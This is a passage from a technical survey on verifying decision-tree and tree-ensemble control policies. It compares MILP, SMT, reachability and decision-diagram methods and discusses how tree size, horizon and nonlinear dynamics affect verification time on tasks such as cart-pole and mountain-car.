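A loose relaxation can make this slow. With M = 100, the five-node tree pushes right at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, but the relaxed constraints allow z₁ = 0.99, z₂ = 0.01 and z₃ = 0. For example, the first leaf's bound becomes θ ≤ −0.014 + 100 × 0.01 = 0.986, which holds. The first two leaves both push left, so the relaxed controller pushes left with full force. The same values remain possible at later steps until the pole is far beyond the failure limit. The relaxation therefore contains a run in which the controller pushes the pole over, and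 the solver has to branch to rule it out.

A smaller M helps only partly. If the model limits θ to ±0.21 and ω to ±3, the smallest valid values of M still allow z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 0.6 at the same state, which again gives a full push to the left. Biggs and Perakis use a three-leaf tree to show that the big-M relaxation has fractional corner points for any choice of M.

Biggs and Perakis's projected encoding has no fractional extreme points for a single tree, so maximising a linear quantity over one tree requires no branching. It still allows the same mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, because the state (0.1, 0) lies between two regions where the controller pushes left. More importantly, the guarantee disappears once other constraints are added. Biggs and Perakis show this by adding one inequality, w₁ + w₂ ≤ 3, to a small tree with inputs w₁ and w₂. Unrolling the control loop adds the dynamics as constraints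 at every step, so the guarantee does not carry over.

Such interactions can sharply increase the running time. In their experiments, going from 8 to 16 trees roughly doubled the formula but raised the average time from 8.5 to 103 seconds. With 32 trees, 32% of the runs reached the 30-minute limit. These forests apply many trees to the same input, whereas a closed loop applies one tree to many linked states, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of a longer horizon.

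For sums of trees, MILP now seems to be the better choice. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the MILP solver Gurobi with the SMT solver Z3 on the same queries. Each query searches for a "glitch", where a small increase in one input makes the output jump and then jump back. The formula contains a copy of the ensemble for each of three nearby inputs, with binary variables for the threshold tests and continuous variables for the leaves. On 10 of 15 models, Z3 did not finish any query within 5,000 seconds, while Gurobi ran out of time on about 2% of its queries. On one model where both solvers finished every query, Gurobi averaged 0.8 seconds and Z3 averaged 1,149. The paper also proves that finding glitches is NP-complete, even when every tree has depth 4.

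This ranking may not hold for closed loops. Heck and colleagues worked on a different problem, choosing policies for systems with finitely many states, and found that a single large encoding was orders of magnitude slower than a SAT-based search combined with a specialised numerical method. Chang and colleagues also divided the work in their closed-loop proofs, using Z3 for the logical choices and Gurobi for the numerical constraints. None of the three studies compares a pure SMT encoding with a pure MILP encoding on the closed loop of a tree.

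### Nonlinear dynamics

The dynamics so far have been linear, but in mountain-car the next velocity depends on cos(3x). In cart-pole, the equation for the pole's angular acceleration contains sin θ, cos θ and ω² sin θ, and divides by a term with cos² θ. The formula needs a copy of these expressions for every step, regardless of the tree's size.

Adding sine to real arithmetic makes satisfiability undecidable, so no SMT solver can decide every such formula exactly. Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation for cart-pole, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. At the 12-degree limit, θ and sin θ differ by only about 0.0015. But a proof about the original equations has to allow for the error at every step, and small errors grow because an upright pole is unstable.

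Chang and colleagues include the error for mountain-car by enclosing the cosine between two straight lines. Where the cosine curves downwards, the lower line is the chord between the ends of an interval and the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint. Where it curves upwards, the chord is the upper line and the tangent is the lower. The formula allows any value between the lines, so it includes every true run and some false ones.

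The gap between the lines is at most h²/8 for an interval of width h. In mountain-car the position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, so 3x covers 5.4 radians. With 6 intervals, the gap can reach about 0.1. The dynamics multiply the cosine by 0.0025, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.00025 in the velocity at each step, a quarter of the engine's contribution. With 54 intervals, the uncertainty falls to about 0.000003.

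The simplest MILP encoding uses one binary variable per interval per step, so 54 intervals add 10,800 binaries over 200 steps. Shrinking the tree from 128 leaves to 3 reduces the leaf binaries from 25,600 to 600 but doesn't change the number of interval binaries. For cart-pole, the pieces have to cover combinations of θ and ω, so halving their width in both directions quadruples the number of pieces.

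Even a very small tree can therefore take too long to verify. For a three-leaf mountain-car tree, Chang and colleagues' solver needed more than 60,000 seconds once the horizon exceeded 64 steps, although the formula for 65 steps has only 130 threshold tests.

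## How reachable sets split at the branches of a tree

An unrolled formula contains every leaf at every step, including leaves the system cannot reach at that step. Reachability analysis works forwards from the start set, so it processes only the leaves the current set overlaps. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many separate sets it has to track.

### One control step

Schilling and colleagues maintain a queue of sets, each paired with a time. At first the queue holds only the start set at time 0. The algorithm then repeats four steps until the queue is empty:

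1. Take a set from the queue and place it at the root of the tree.
2. At every test, compare the threshold with the smallest box around the set. If the box lies entirely on one side, send the set down that branch unchanged. If the threshold passes through the box, cut the box there and send one piece down each branch.
3. Move each piece that arrives at a leaf through the dynamics for one control period, with the leaf's action held fixed. This gives one set that contains all states during the period, for checking safety, and another that contains the states at its end.
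4. Put the second set into the queue with the new time, unless it has reached the horizon.

The five-node cart-pole tree splits the standard start box at its root, because the box has pole angles θ from −0.05 to 0.05 and the root's threshold is −0.014. The piece with θ below −0.014 goes to the first leaf, which pushes left. The other piece goes to the second test, which compares the angular velocity ω with a threshold of −0.201. Since ω is at least −0.05 throughout this piece, it isn't split again and goes to the leaf that pushes right.

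One control period later, the piece pushed left has θ between about −0.05 and −0.011, so it crosses the root's threshold again and splits in two. The piece pushed right has θ between about −0.017 and 0.05 and ω between about −0.21 and −0.10. It crosses both thresholds and splits into three, so the second decision leaves five pieces.

### The bound of L^T sets

In a tree with L leaves, a set can overlap at most L leaf regions. Each step therefore multiplies the number of sets by at most L, and T steps produce at most L^T sets. The five-node tree has three leaves, so the bound for two decisions is nine, compared with the five pieces above. If T is written in binary, the bound is doubly exponential in the length of the input. Schilling and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable for an algorithm that computes the whole reachable set, although the yes-or-no question is only PSPACE-complete.

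In practice the number of sets is usually far lower, because most sets lie entirely in one leaf region. Such a set needs at most D comparisons and one computation of the dynamics, however many leaves the tree has. If every history contains c cuts into two pieces, there are 2^c sets at the end. Over 200 steps, 10 cuts give 1,024 sets and 100 cuts give about 10^30.

Neighbouring leaves often share an action. If all the leaves that a set overlaps have the same action, the algorithm can move the whole set without cutting it, and the result is no less precise.

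Merging the pieces does not work when only some of the leaves agree. Schilling (2023), in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, gives the example of a tree that tests the signs of two variables and chooses −1 if they match and +1 if they differ. The tree splits a box around the origin into four pieces, with the same action in opposite corners. Any box that covers two opposite corners also covers states where the tree picks the other action, so the algorithm has to follow all four pieces separately.

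### Two systems under one tree

A tree with two leaves is enough to show how much the dynamics matter. The tree sets u = +1 if x ≤ 0 and u = −1 otherwise. The table lists the pieces of the reachable set after the cut at each decision for two systems, ignoring whether intervals include their endpoints.

| Decision | x′ = x + u, starting from [−0.4, 0.6] | x′ = 2x + u, starting from [−1, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- |
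| First | [−0.4, 0] and [0, 0.6] | [−1, 0] and [0, 1] |
| Second | [0.6, 1] and [−1, −0.4] | [−1, 0] and [0, 1], each twice |
| Third | [−0.4, 0] and [0, 0.6] | [−1, 0] and [0, 1], each four times |

In the first system, the tree cuts the start set once. The two pieces then land on opposite sides of the threshold and neither straddles it, so there are two pieces at every step. After two steps they are back where they started, so the sets repeat forever.

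The second system doubles all distances. Each half of the interval expands to cover [−1, 1], so the next decision splits every piece again. After T decisions there are 2^T pieces, one for each sequence of actions, and every sequence occurs for some start state. At T = 200 there are about 10^60 pieces.

However, all these pieces cover the same interval. An algorithm that discards any set contained in another never has more than two pieces left, [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. There are still 2^T action histories, but the algorithm does not need to follow them separately because the future depends only on the current state.

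Discarding works here because the pieces end up in the same place. In the subset-sum construction, the pieces of the variable y also coincide after every cut, but the sets differ in their running sums. The eight subsets of {3, 5, 6} have eight different sums, so after three steps there are eight sets and none contains another.

Both systems in the table use the same tree, so the number of leaves cannot explain the difference between them. Adding a thousand leaves for states with x > 2 would create no extra pieces in either system. Schilling and colleagues likewise found that the main influence on their method was how often the reachable sets partially crossed a decision boundary.

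### Why the computed sets are too large

The intervals in the example are exact. In several dimensions, every practical way to store a set makes some operation inexact.

Boxes suit the tree, because cutting a box at an axis-aligned threshold gives two boxes. They are harder to use for the dynamics. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step and starts from a square. The image is a diamond, and the smallest box around it is a square with twice the area. If the tool replaces the set by a box at every step, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps the system has made a full turn and the true set is back at the original square, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. The error arises because a box does not record which values of one variable go with which values of the other. When such errors build up over many steps, this is known as the wrapping effect.

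A zonotope keeps these correlations. It is a centrally symmetric polytope, consisting of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. A linear map only has to multiply the centre and the generators by its matrix, so it carries a zonotope exactly, and a constant shift only moves the centre.

Zonotopes are poorly suited to cutting. If a vertical threshold passes through the middle of the diamond, each half is a triangle, which is not a zonotope because it is not centrally symmetric. Any zonotope that contains a triangle has at least twice its area, so each half needs a zonotope at least as large as the whole diamond.

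Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) compare many such representations in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations for the coefficients αᵢ, can represent linear maps and cuts exactly, but their description grows with every cut, and finding the smallest box around the set requires solving linear programs.

Schilling and colleagues store reachable sets as Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to bound the error. Taylor models follow nonlinear dynamics closely. When a threshold crosses a set, the method replaces the set with a box that encloses it and splits the box at the threshold. They report that most of the approximation error comes from replacing the set with a box.

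König and colleagues use boxes for cart-pole, where the policies switch actions frequently and cuts are the main problem. For a version of mountain-car with continuous actions, they use zonotopes, because position and velocity depend strongly on each other. They limit each zonotope to 24 generators by replacing the smallest with a box, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

### How small errors cause extra splits

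An oversized set can cause false alarms. It can also overlap a leaf region that the true set doesn't, which creates an extra piece with a different action.

Suppose a tool enlarges each interval in the first example system by a small ε at both ends in every step. After two steps the intervals are [−0.4 − 2ε, 2ε] and [−2ε, 0.6 + 2ε] instead of [−0.4, 0] and [0, 0.6]. Both cross the threshold, so there are four pieces where the exact computation has two. All four border on 0, and each splits in the same way two steps later. The number of pieces doubles every two steps and reaches about 10^30 at step 200, however small ε is.

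Some enlargement is unavoidable, since computer arithmetic has limited precision and a sound tool has to round outwards. König and colleagues compared trees before and after pruning. Pruning did not change any actions, but the average number of verified cart-pole steps fell from 64.1 to 63.5, which they attribute to rounding near the thresholds.

They also measured how much larger their boxes were than necessary by comparing the computed box after one step with the smallest box around the true image. Across 18,581 boxes from cart-pole runs, the median excess was at most 0.02% of the width in every dimension. This comparison leaves out the effect of lost correlations. For example, the rotating square would have an excess of zero because its computed box is the smallest possible, even though the area doubles at every step.

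Another of their tests captures both kinds of error. They took the part of the start set that led to the first apparent violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes were safe beyond the step at which the original analysis had failed, so over-approximation had reduced the number of steps that analysis could verify.

The errors mattered much less for mountain-car. König and colleagues simulated runs from the 2,737 start regions for which they had no proof and found a real failure in 2,698 of them, so at most 39 could have been false alarms.

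### Discarding redundant sets

The Reduce step in König and colleagues' verifier removes duplicate sets, then removes every set that lies inside another set with the same action. This does not change the verdict, because any behavior that starts in the smaller set also starts in the larger one.

In the example with the error ε, Reduce is enough to stop the doubling. The extra pieces lie next to the threshold, inside larger pieces with the same action, so two sets remain after every step. The outer ends of these sets still move outward by ε per step. In the second system, Reduce keeps two copies of the interval, one for each action. The next decision splits them into four pieces, and Reduce then removes two.

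Reaching a verdict does not require the actions to match. König and colleagues probably require a match because they record each set's action history and use it to trace failures back to earlier states.

Comparing every pair among K sets for containment takes up to K² checks. Each check is fast for boxes, since it only compares the two ends in each dimension. For zonotopes, containment is coNP-hard to decide, as Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) explain in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*. They analyse a fast approximation by Sadraddini and Tedrake that is reliable in practice, and prove a guarantee for its accuracy. An approximate check is safe if its only errors are missed containments, because a missed containment just leaves a redundant set in the queue.

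Reduce has no effect on sets that overlap without one containing the other, or on a set that two others cover only jointly. A tool could merge such sets into one larger set, which Althoff and colleagues list as a standard way to simplify an analysis. But the merged set may contain states the system cannot reach, which can cause false alarms and further cuts. König and colleagues never merge sets, and most of their cart-pole runs eventually ran out of memory.

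For goal properties there is another saving. Once a set lies entirely inside the goal, the verifier can drop it.

### Dividing the start set

Smaller start sets are less likely to lie across a threshold. Schilling and colleagues recommend dividing the start set so that, ideally, all or none of the states in a part cross a boundary at any given step. In the first example system, dividing the start set at 0 prevents every later cut if the arithmetic is exact.

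Smaller parts also reduce the approximation error, and a tool can verify them one after another, which limits peak memory use. The disadvantage is the number of parts. For mountain-car, König and colleagues use 16,384 start regions, each about 0.000012 wide. This is feasible because only the car's position varies at the start. In cart-pole, all four variables vary, so the same number of regions would divide each variable's range into only about 11 intervals.

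Division also helps less when the dynamics push nearby states apart. In the second example system, 1,024 equal parts avoid all cuts for the first 10 decisions. By then each part has expanded to the full interval [−1, 1], and the next decision cuts all of them. Each further decision without a cut requires twice as many parts.

### Proofs for unlimited time

If the sets at some step contain no new states, continuing the analysis will not find any either. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, state the condition as

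Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁,

where Xₜ is the computed set at step t. A tool that finds such a fixpoint, and has found no unsafe state so far, has proved safety for unlimited time. The first example system satisfies the condition after two steps and the second after one. There is no guarantee that a fixpoint will ever appear, which is consistent with the undecidability of the general problem.

Schilling and colleagues apply the idea to each branch of the search. A branch can end when sets from elsewhere in the search cover its current set, and if all branches end this way, the proof holds for all time. Containment is difficult to check for Taylor models, so they check it only immediately after a cut, when the pieces are boxes.

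This is how they extended their cart-pole proof from 25 steps to unlimited time. They found a fixpoint only for the pole's angle and angular velocity, leaving out the cart's position and velocity. This is valid for the pole because neither the tree nor the pole's motion in their equations depends on either omitted variable. But it means the proof does not rule out the cart eventually running off the end of the track.

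A variable that keeps increasing can prevent a fixpoint. Bacci and colleagues analysed neural networks that control a car following another car at constant speed. When their sets included the cars' absolute positions, every step added new states further down the road. They obtained proofs after switching to sets that bound the distance between the cars instead of their positions, along with speeds and acceleration. For cart-pole they also ignored the cart's position.

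Their results also indicate how many sets can remain after pruning. In three successful cart-pole proofs with the standard time step, they found a fixpoint after 100 steps on average, with 125 polyhedra left. Across all their tasks, the successful proofs averaged at most about two polyhedra per step. These averages exclude the controllers for which they found no proof within five minutes, including three of the six for cart-pole with that time step. Those controllers may well have produced many more sets.

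The fixpoint check of Schilling and colleagues does not apply when the system changes over time, because the same state may then lead to a different future if the system reaches it later.

### Neural controllers and general-purpose tools

Schilling and colleagues contrast trees with neural controllers that output a continuous quantity, such as a force. Such a network usually gives similar actions for similar states, so a small set of states stays together after a step. In the first example system, replacing the tree with the continuous rule u = −x/2 would turn [−0.4, 0.6] into the single interval [−0.2, 0.3]. A tree can give opposite actions for states on either side of a threshold, however close they are, which can make it harder to handle than a network in this kind of analysis.

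The contrast applies to continuous actions, but a network can also choose from a short list of actions, as in standard cart-pole. Bacci and colleagues study networks that do this by selecting the action with the highest output. They have to consider each possible action separately, much as for a tree, and solve a mixed-integer program for every direction in which they bound a set, because the boundaries between a network's actions are not axis-aligned. For a tree, the corresponding work is a few comparisons with thresholds.

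A tool benefits from this structure only if it uses it. Any tree-controlled system is also a hybrid automaton, a general model that combines continuous motion with discrete switching. Schilling and colleagues encoded their test systems this way, with one mode for each action and a transition from every mode to every mode. The condition for switching to an action lists all paths to leaves with that action. Their largest tree, which steers a quadrotor drone, has 89 leaves, 8 actions and depth 10. Its automaton has 64 transitions, and the transitions out of each mode together cover all 89 leaf regions. In the tree itself, a set that no branch splits reaches its leaf after at most 10 comparisons.

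They then ran the general reachability tool JuliaReach on the encoded systems. In every case it got stuck the first time it had to cut a set, and they stopped it after several minutes without progress. On cart-pole it completed 4 of 25 control periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck in the fifth and reported numerical instability. (This run presumably used a smaller start set, since the standard box needs a cut at the first decision.)

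The paper's own method is built on JuliaReach and uses its Taylor-model code for the dynamics, so the comparison mainly isolates how the two approaches handle the tree. The general tool does not use the fact that only a few leaves are relevant or that switching can happen only at fixed times. It computes many intersections between sets and switching conditions, which is slow and adds error. The experiment covers only one general tool and one encoding, so another combination might do better.

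## Experiments that vary tree size, tree count or horizon

Chang and colleagues timed the verification of the same policy written in two exactly equivalent forms. For mountain-car, the forms are a neural network with a single hidden neuron and a tree with three leaves. The dynamics and the property are also the same, so any difference in verification time comes from the form of the controller.

### Longer horizons

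The first experiments unrolled the loop into a single formula, with a limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) per run. The solver finished within the limit up to T = 38 for the network and up to T = 64 for the tree. For cart-pole, it did not finish beyond T = 10 (a fifth of a second of balancing at 50 decisions a second) for any tree or network.

Neither mountain-car horizon is long enough for the car to reach the goal. The paper lists start positions between −0.11 and −0.1, which is part of the way up the right-hand slope. Under Gymnasium's equations, a car released there needs about 70 steps to back up the left-hand slope and then reach the goal, even with the engine always at full power. It takes longer from the standard start positions, which are lower in the valley. The goal property is therefore false for every controller at T = 64, so any run that finished must have returned a counterexample.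 The times show how the search slows down as the formula grows, but they don't show how long it takes to prove that the car reaches the goal.

Their other method handles the full task. It encodes only s steps at once, with s = 1 or 2, and computes a box that contains every state the system can be in after those steps. This box is the start set for the next s steps. With T = 200 and s = 1, the solver solves 200 small problems that each contain one copy of the controller, instead of one problem with 200 copies.

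A single box loses precision because it keeps neither the correlations between variables nor the gaps between pieces that the tree has separated. The earlier two-leaf tree, for example, sets u = +1 if x ≤ 0 and u = −1 otherwise, with x′ = x + u and the start set [−0.4, 0.6]. After one step the states lie in two intervals, from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. The smallest box around them is [−1, 1], and with s = 1 the computed set stays at [−1, 1] forever, although the true set returns to [−0.4, 0.6] every second step. With s = 2 the solver handles both steps before forming a box, so it gets [−0.4, 0.6] exactly. A larger s gives tighter boxes but longer formulas.

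König and colleagues never merge sets, so the number of sets grows. Using one box per round prevents this growth, but a false alarm becomes more likely with every round.

With this method, Chang and colleagues reached T = 200 on mountain-car and T = 25 on cart-pole. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the equivalent network on mountain-car, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. The cart-pole property is fairly weak, since it only requires the pole to be within 12 degrees of upright at the end of the horizon.

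The factor of 21 also depends on the solver. Chang and colleagues used their own program, which combines Z3 and Gurobi, for both forms of the controller. They did not run a verifier designed for neural networks, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

### Deeper trees and larger ensembles

Most experiments that vary depth or tree count check properties of a single decision by a tree ensemble, so they involve no dynamics. Sato and colleagues used an ensemble that predicts house prices from seven features, such as the size of the living room. One property they checked is that the predicted price is always below 10 million. Z3 settled this property in a single call each time, so the effect of size is easy to see.

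| Maximum depth, with 100 trees | Solver time (s) | Number of trees, with maximum depth 3 | Solver time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.94 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 15 | 150 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 207 | 200 | 648 |
| 9 | 2,464 | 250 | 6,966 |
| 11 | 7,602 | 300 | 52,133 |
| 14 | 55,320 | 320 | 72,109 |

The next size up in each series, depth 15 or 330 trees, exceeded the limit of 24 hours.

Each extra level can double the number of paths in a tree, and therefore the length of the formula. Between depths 2 and 9, verification time grew by a factor of almost four per level, slightly slower than the square of the maximum number of leaves. Beyond depth 9, it roughly doubled per level. A likely reason for the slower growth is that some paths had no training examples left to separate, so the tree stopped growing along them.

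The number of trees had a less regular effect. Going from 100 to 150 trees barely changed the time, but going from 150 to 200 multiplied it by 500, although the formula grew by only a third. This may be because the largest leaf values of all the trees in the smaller ensembles add up to less than 10 million, which would let the solver prove the property without checking combinations of leaves. Once the sum exceeds that limit, the solver has to show that the leaves with the largest values cannot all be active together.

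Total leaf count is a poor predictor of verification time here. An ensemble of 320 trees of depth 3 has at most 2,560 leaves and took 20 hours to verify, while one with 100 trees of depth 5 can have 3,200 leaves and took 15 seconds.

Verification time depends on the property as well as the ensemble. Sato and colleagues also checked whether the predicted price is always above 50,000 and found that it is not. When a property fails, their method calls Z3 repeatedly to map the regions where it fails. With 100 trees, this took 12 minutes at depth 3 and 15 hours at depth 4. They concluded that the method is practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5.

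### Fewer leaf combinations

The version of VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* enumerates combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and abandons a combination as soon as their boxes no longer overlap. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested it on random forests that predict from six inputs whether two vehicles will collide, checking whether the prediction stays the same when every input changes by up to 0.05.

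The tool in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* no longer has to go through every combination. It adds up the smallest and largest values that the remaining trees could contribute within the current box. If these bounds settle the property, it stops there. Otherwise it divides the box along the leaves of one more tree and computes new bounds for each part.

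| Maximum depth | Trees | Enumeration (s) | Enumeration, forest trained on noisy data (s) | With bounds (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 56 | 209 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 286 | 904 | 1 |
| 15 | 20 | 273 | 2,779 | 1 |
| 15 | 25 | 1,651 | 12,833 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 367 | 7,640 | not tested |
| 20 | 25 | 2,520 | 53,387 | not tested |

With enumeration, five more trees made verification of the original forests five to seven times slower. Raising the maximum depth from 15 to 20 made it at most 1.5 times slower. Training on the noisy data made verification up to 21 times slower at the same depth limit and tree count. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani inspected the trees and found that many branches in the original forests stopped well before the limit, so those forests had fewer combinations to check. Maximum depth is only a limit set for training, so two forests with the same maximum depth can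 differ greatly in size.

The number of inputs also matters, because leaves of different trees are more likely to have incompatible boxes when the trees test the same few variables. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels as inputs, enumeration became intractable at five trees of depth 10, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped that run after 72 hours. The version with bounds could check robustness to small changes in every pixel for 50 trees of depth 10. For random forests, this took 12 seconds with 25 trees and about two hours with 50. For boosted trees, it took about five minutes with 25 trees and about six and a half hours with 50. It gave no result with 75 trees.

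Memory is less of a problem for VoTE's algorithm, because it works through one branch at a time. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) compared VoTE with Silva, which uses a similar approach. On a forest of 75 trees with depth 5, VoTE used 68 megabytes and Silva used 51 gigabytes, but their running times differed by only about 20%.

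They also tested VoTE on controllers that advise pilots whether and how to turn to avoid collisions with other aircraft. The controllers were ensembles of 200 trees with depth 10 that imitate neural networks. Most of the ten properties took about a second to check per ensemble, and the slowest took about ten minutes. The properties restrict single pieces of advice, such as when "clear of conflict" is allowed, so verifying them does not show that two aircraft following the advice stay apart.

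All these limits date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers have since tackled more demanding problems, such as the search for glitches by Chandra and colleagues. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the input space is sensitive to changes, rather than only checking whether a sensitive input exists. Their algorithm XCount gives a probabilistic guarantee on the count and outperformed other counting methods on their benchmarks.

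### Grouping states by predicates

Closed-loop proofs also exist for tree ensembles, mostly in planning problems where the state consists of whole numbers. Each leaf in these ensembles holds a score for every action, and the policy picks the action with the highest total score. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first verification method designed for such policies.

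The method uses a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, and groups together states that satisfy the same ones. Suppose a tank's level x is a whole number from 0 to 100. It starts at 50, and levels of 60 or more are unsafe. The policy adds one unit when x is below 50, removes one when x is from 50 to 54, and adds one when x is 55 or more.

The single predicate "x ≥ 60" divides the levels into two groups, safe and unsafe. The policy would raise the level from 59 to 60, so the safe group has a transition to the unsafe one. This is a false alarm, because a run that starts at 50 never reaches 59. Adding the predicate "x ≤ 50" separates levels 0 to 50 from levels 51 to 59. From any level between 0 and 50, the next level is also in that range, so a run that starts there stays safe for unlimited time.

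The verifier spends most of its time finding the transitions. For every pair of groups and every action, it checks whether the first group contains a state where the policy chooses that action and the action can lead to the second group. Each query contains one copy of the ensemble and one copy of the dynamics, however long the runs are. The total time depends on how many groups the proof needs and how hard each query is to solve. If the groups allow an unsafe path that no real run can follow, the method adds predicates and tries again.

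Jain and colleagues answer the queries with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas starts with a box of inputs and narrows it until the box overlaps only one leaf of every tree. It accepts only boxes as constraints, but the dynamics and many predicates relate several variables, so Jain and colleagues add trees that subtract a large penalty from an action's score whenever a constraint is violated. For whole-number variables, this takes one extra tree for each violating combination of values, so the number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint. This is manageable because the constraints in these problems usually involve few variables.

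The policies have 5 to 30 trees with maximum depths from 4 to 15, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The domains include stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, and storing aircraft parts that arrive in the wrong order. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and Gurobi on the same queries, except on the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. With one exception, verifying an ensemble was faster than verifying the neural network it had learned from, often by orders of magnitude. For several ensembles the proof took seconds, while verifying the network did not finish within 12 hours.

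One of their experiments varies a robot's starting distance from a wall, which is close to varying the horizon. The wheeled robot starts K steps away, and the proof has to show that it never drives into the wall. For a neural policy known never to drive into a wall directly in front of it, verification time stayed constant as K grew, and the method found the same short reason for safety at every distance. Verification became harder as K grew for another network without this guarantee and for the boosted trees trained on that network, but the random forests were quick to verify.

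### Sets of states as decision diagrams

In their 2026 paper *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller work with exact sets of states. They write each variable in binary, so a variable with 100 possible values takes seven bits. They represent a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which every node tests one bit and identical parts appear only once. A set with a regular structure can have a small diagram even if it contains billions of states, but the diagram for an irregular set can be exponentially large.

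The search starts with the diagram of all start states. Each round checks for unsafe states, removes goal states, divides the rest by the action the policy chooses, and computes all successors of each part at once. If a round finds no new states, the policy is safe for unlimited time. The sets can be exact here because every variable is a whole number with a limited range, so there are no false alarms.

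The main difficulty is working out in which states the policy chooses each action. Schubert and Höller tried computing this in advance for the whole state space, either by enumerating combinations of leaves or by adding up diagrams for the individual trees. They also tried an incremental version that adds up the tree diagrams in every round, using diagrams simplified to be correct only for the states just reached.

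They ran these versions and predicate abstraction on 30 of the whole-number policies from Jain and colleagues, again with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. The incremental version solved 27 policies and predicate abstraction solved 26. Going through leaf combinations in advance solved 25, and adding up the complete diagrams in advance solved 20. At least one method solved 29 of the 30. The table shows some of the results for Blocksworld (block stacking) and Beluga (aircraft parts).

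| Policy | Trees | Maximum depth | Search rounds | Predicate abstraction (s) | Incremental diagrams (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld 4, cost-aware, boosted | 20 | 4 | 165 | 4 | 2 |
| Blocksworld 6, cost-ignoring, boosted | 20 | 8 | 80 | 58 | 8 |
| Blocksworld 6, cost-aware, boosted | 20 | 8 | 80 | 3,153 | 138 |
| Blocksworld 8, cost-aware, forest | 5 | 6 | 38 | no result | 10 |
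| Blocksworld 8, cost-ignoring, boosted | 30 | 8 | 79 | 12,140 | 1,459 |
| Blocksworld 8, cost-ignoring, forest | 30 | 15 | 74 | no result | no result |
| Beluga 6, forest | 20 | 6 | 17 | 26 | 4 |

The two Blocksworld 6 policies have the same number of trees, maximum depth and number of search rounds, but the cost-aware policy, which also reads variables for action costs, took 54 times as long to verify with predicate abstraction and 17 times as long with incremental diagrams. In Blocksworld 8, predicate abstraction could not handle five trees, though it handled 20 deeper trees in the smaller domain. The number of rounds is also a poor predictor of verification time, since the run with 165 rounds was the fastest in the table.

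Verification cost can depend heavily on the states the system visits. For example, on a boosted policy for Beluga 6 with ten trees of depth 4, every version that worked out the policy in advance failed, while the incremental version needed one second and a single round.

The share of solved policies is probably higher than it would be for an arbitrary sample. Jain and colleagues discarded ensembles that failed in simulation, and when several ensembles earned the same reward and reached the goal equally often, they preferred the one with fewer, shallower trees.

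### Several trees with a linear switch

Each controller in *MoËT* has two to eight trees, called experts, and computes a weighted sum of the state variables for each expert. The expert with the largest sum alone chooses the action. Vasić and colleagues used Z3 to check such controllers on cart-pole for 10 steps with linearised dynamics, and all of them passed.

Controllers with two experts took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds to verify, and the slowest with eight experts took 336 seconds. The depth of the experts made a visible difference when there were few experts, but less when there were many. The switch may be responsible, because choosing the largest of eight sums can involve 28 pairwise comparisons, compared with one for two sums. Each comparison is a slanted boundary in all four state variables, and the formula repeats the switch at each of the 10 steps.

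### What changed along with the size

None of the experiments above varies the number of leaves L while keeping the policy's behaviour, the dynamics and the horizon fixed, so they cannot establish a scaling law in L.

| Study | What it varied | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chang and colleagues | horizon, and tree or network | nothing within each comparison |
| Sato and colleagues | depth and number of trees | the learned function |
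| Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani | depth and number of trees | the learned function |
| Schubert and Höller | ensemble and domain | the policy, the dynamics and the number of rounds |
| *MoËT* | number and depth of experts | the policy |

Retraining a tree at a greater depth produces a different function, which may have more boundaries in the region the system visits or satisfy the property by a smaller margin. Either can make a proof harder, and the timings do not separate these effects from the effect of the extra leaves.

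A better experiment would take a verified tree and split some of its leaves with redundant tests, giving both halves the same action. This is easy to set up, and it doubles or triples L without changing any decision. A reachability method that keeps pieces with the same action together should then take about as long as before, while an unrolled formula would grow and might become slower to solve. The closest existing result is from König and colleagues' pruning experiment, where removing redundant nodes hardly changed the number of steps they could verify.

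## Verified trees on benchmark control tasks and where the analyses stopped

Three groups have published closed-loop analyses of single trees on complete control tasks in enough detail to compare: Bastani and colleagues in 2018, Schilling and colleagues in 2023, and most recently König and colleagues. Some of their analyses ended in a proof, while others stopped because the tree actually failed or because the computer ran out of memory. Only running out of memory reveals a limit of the verifier, so it matters why each analysis ended.

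### Toy Pong and ten steps of cart-pole

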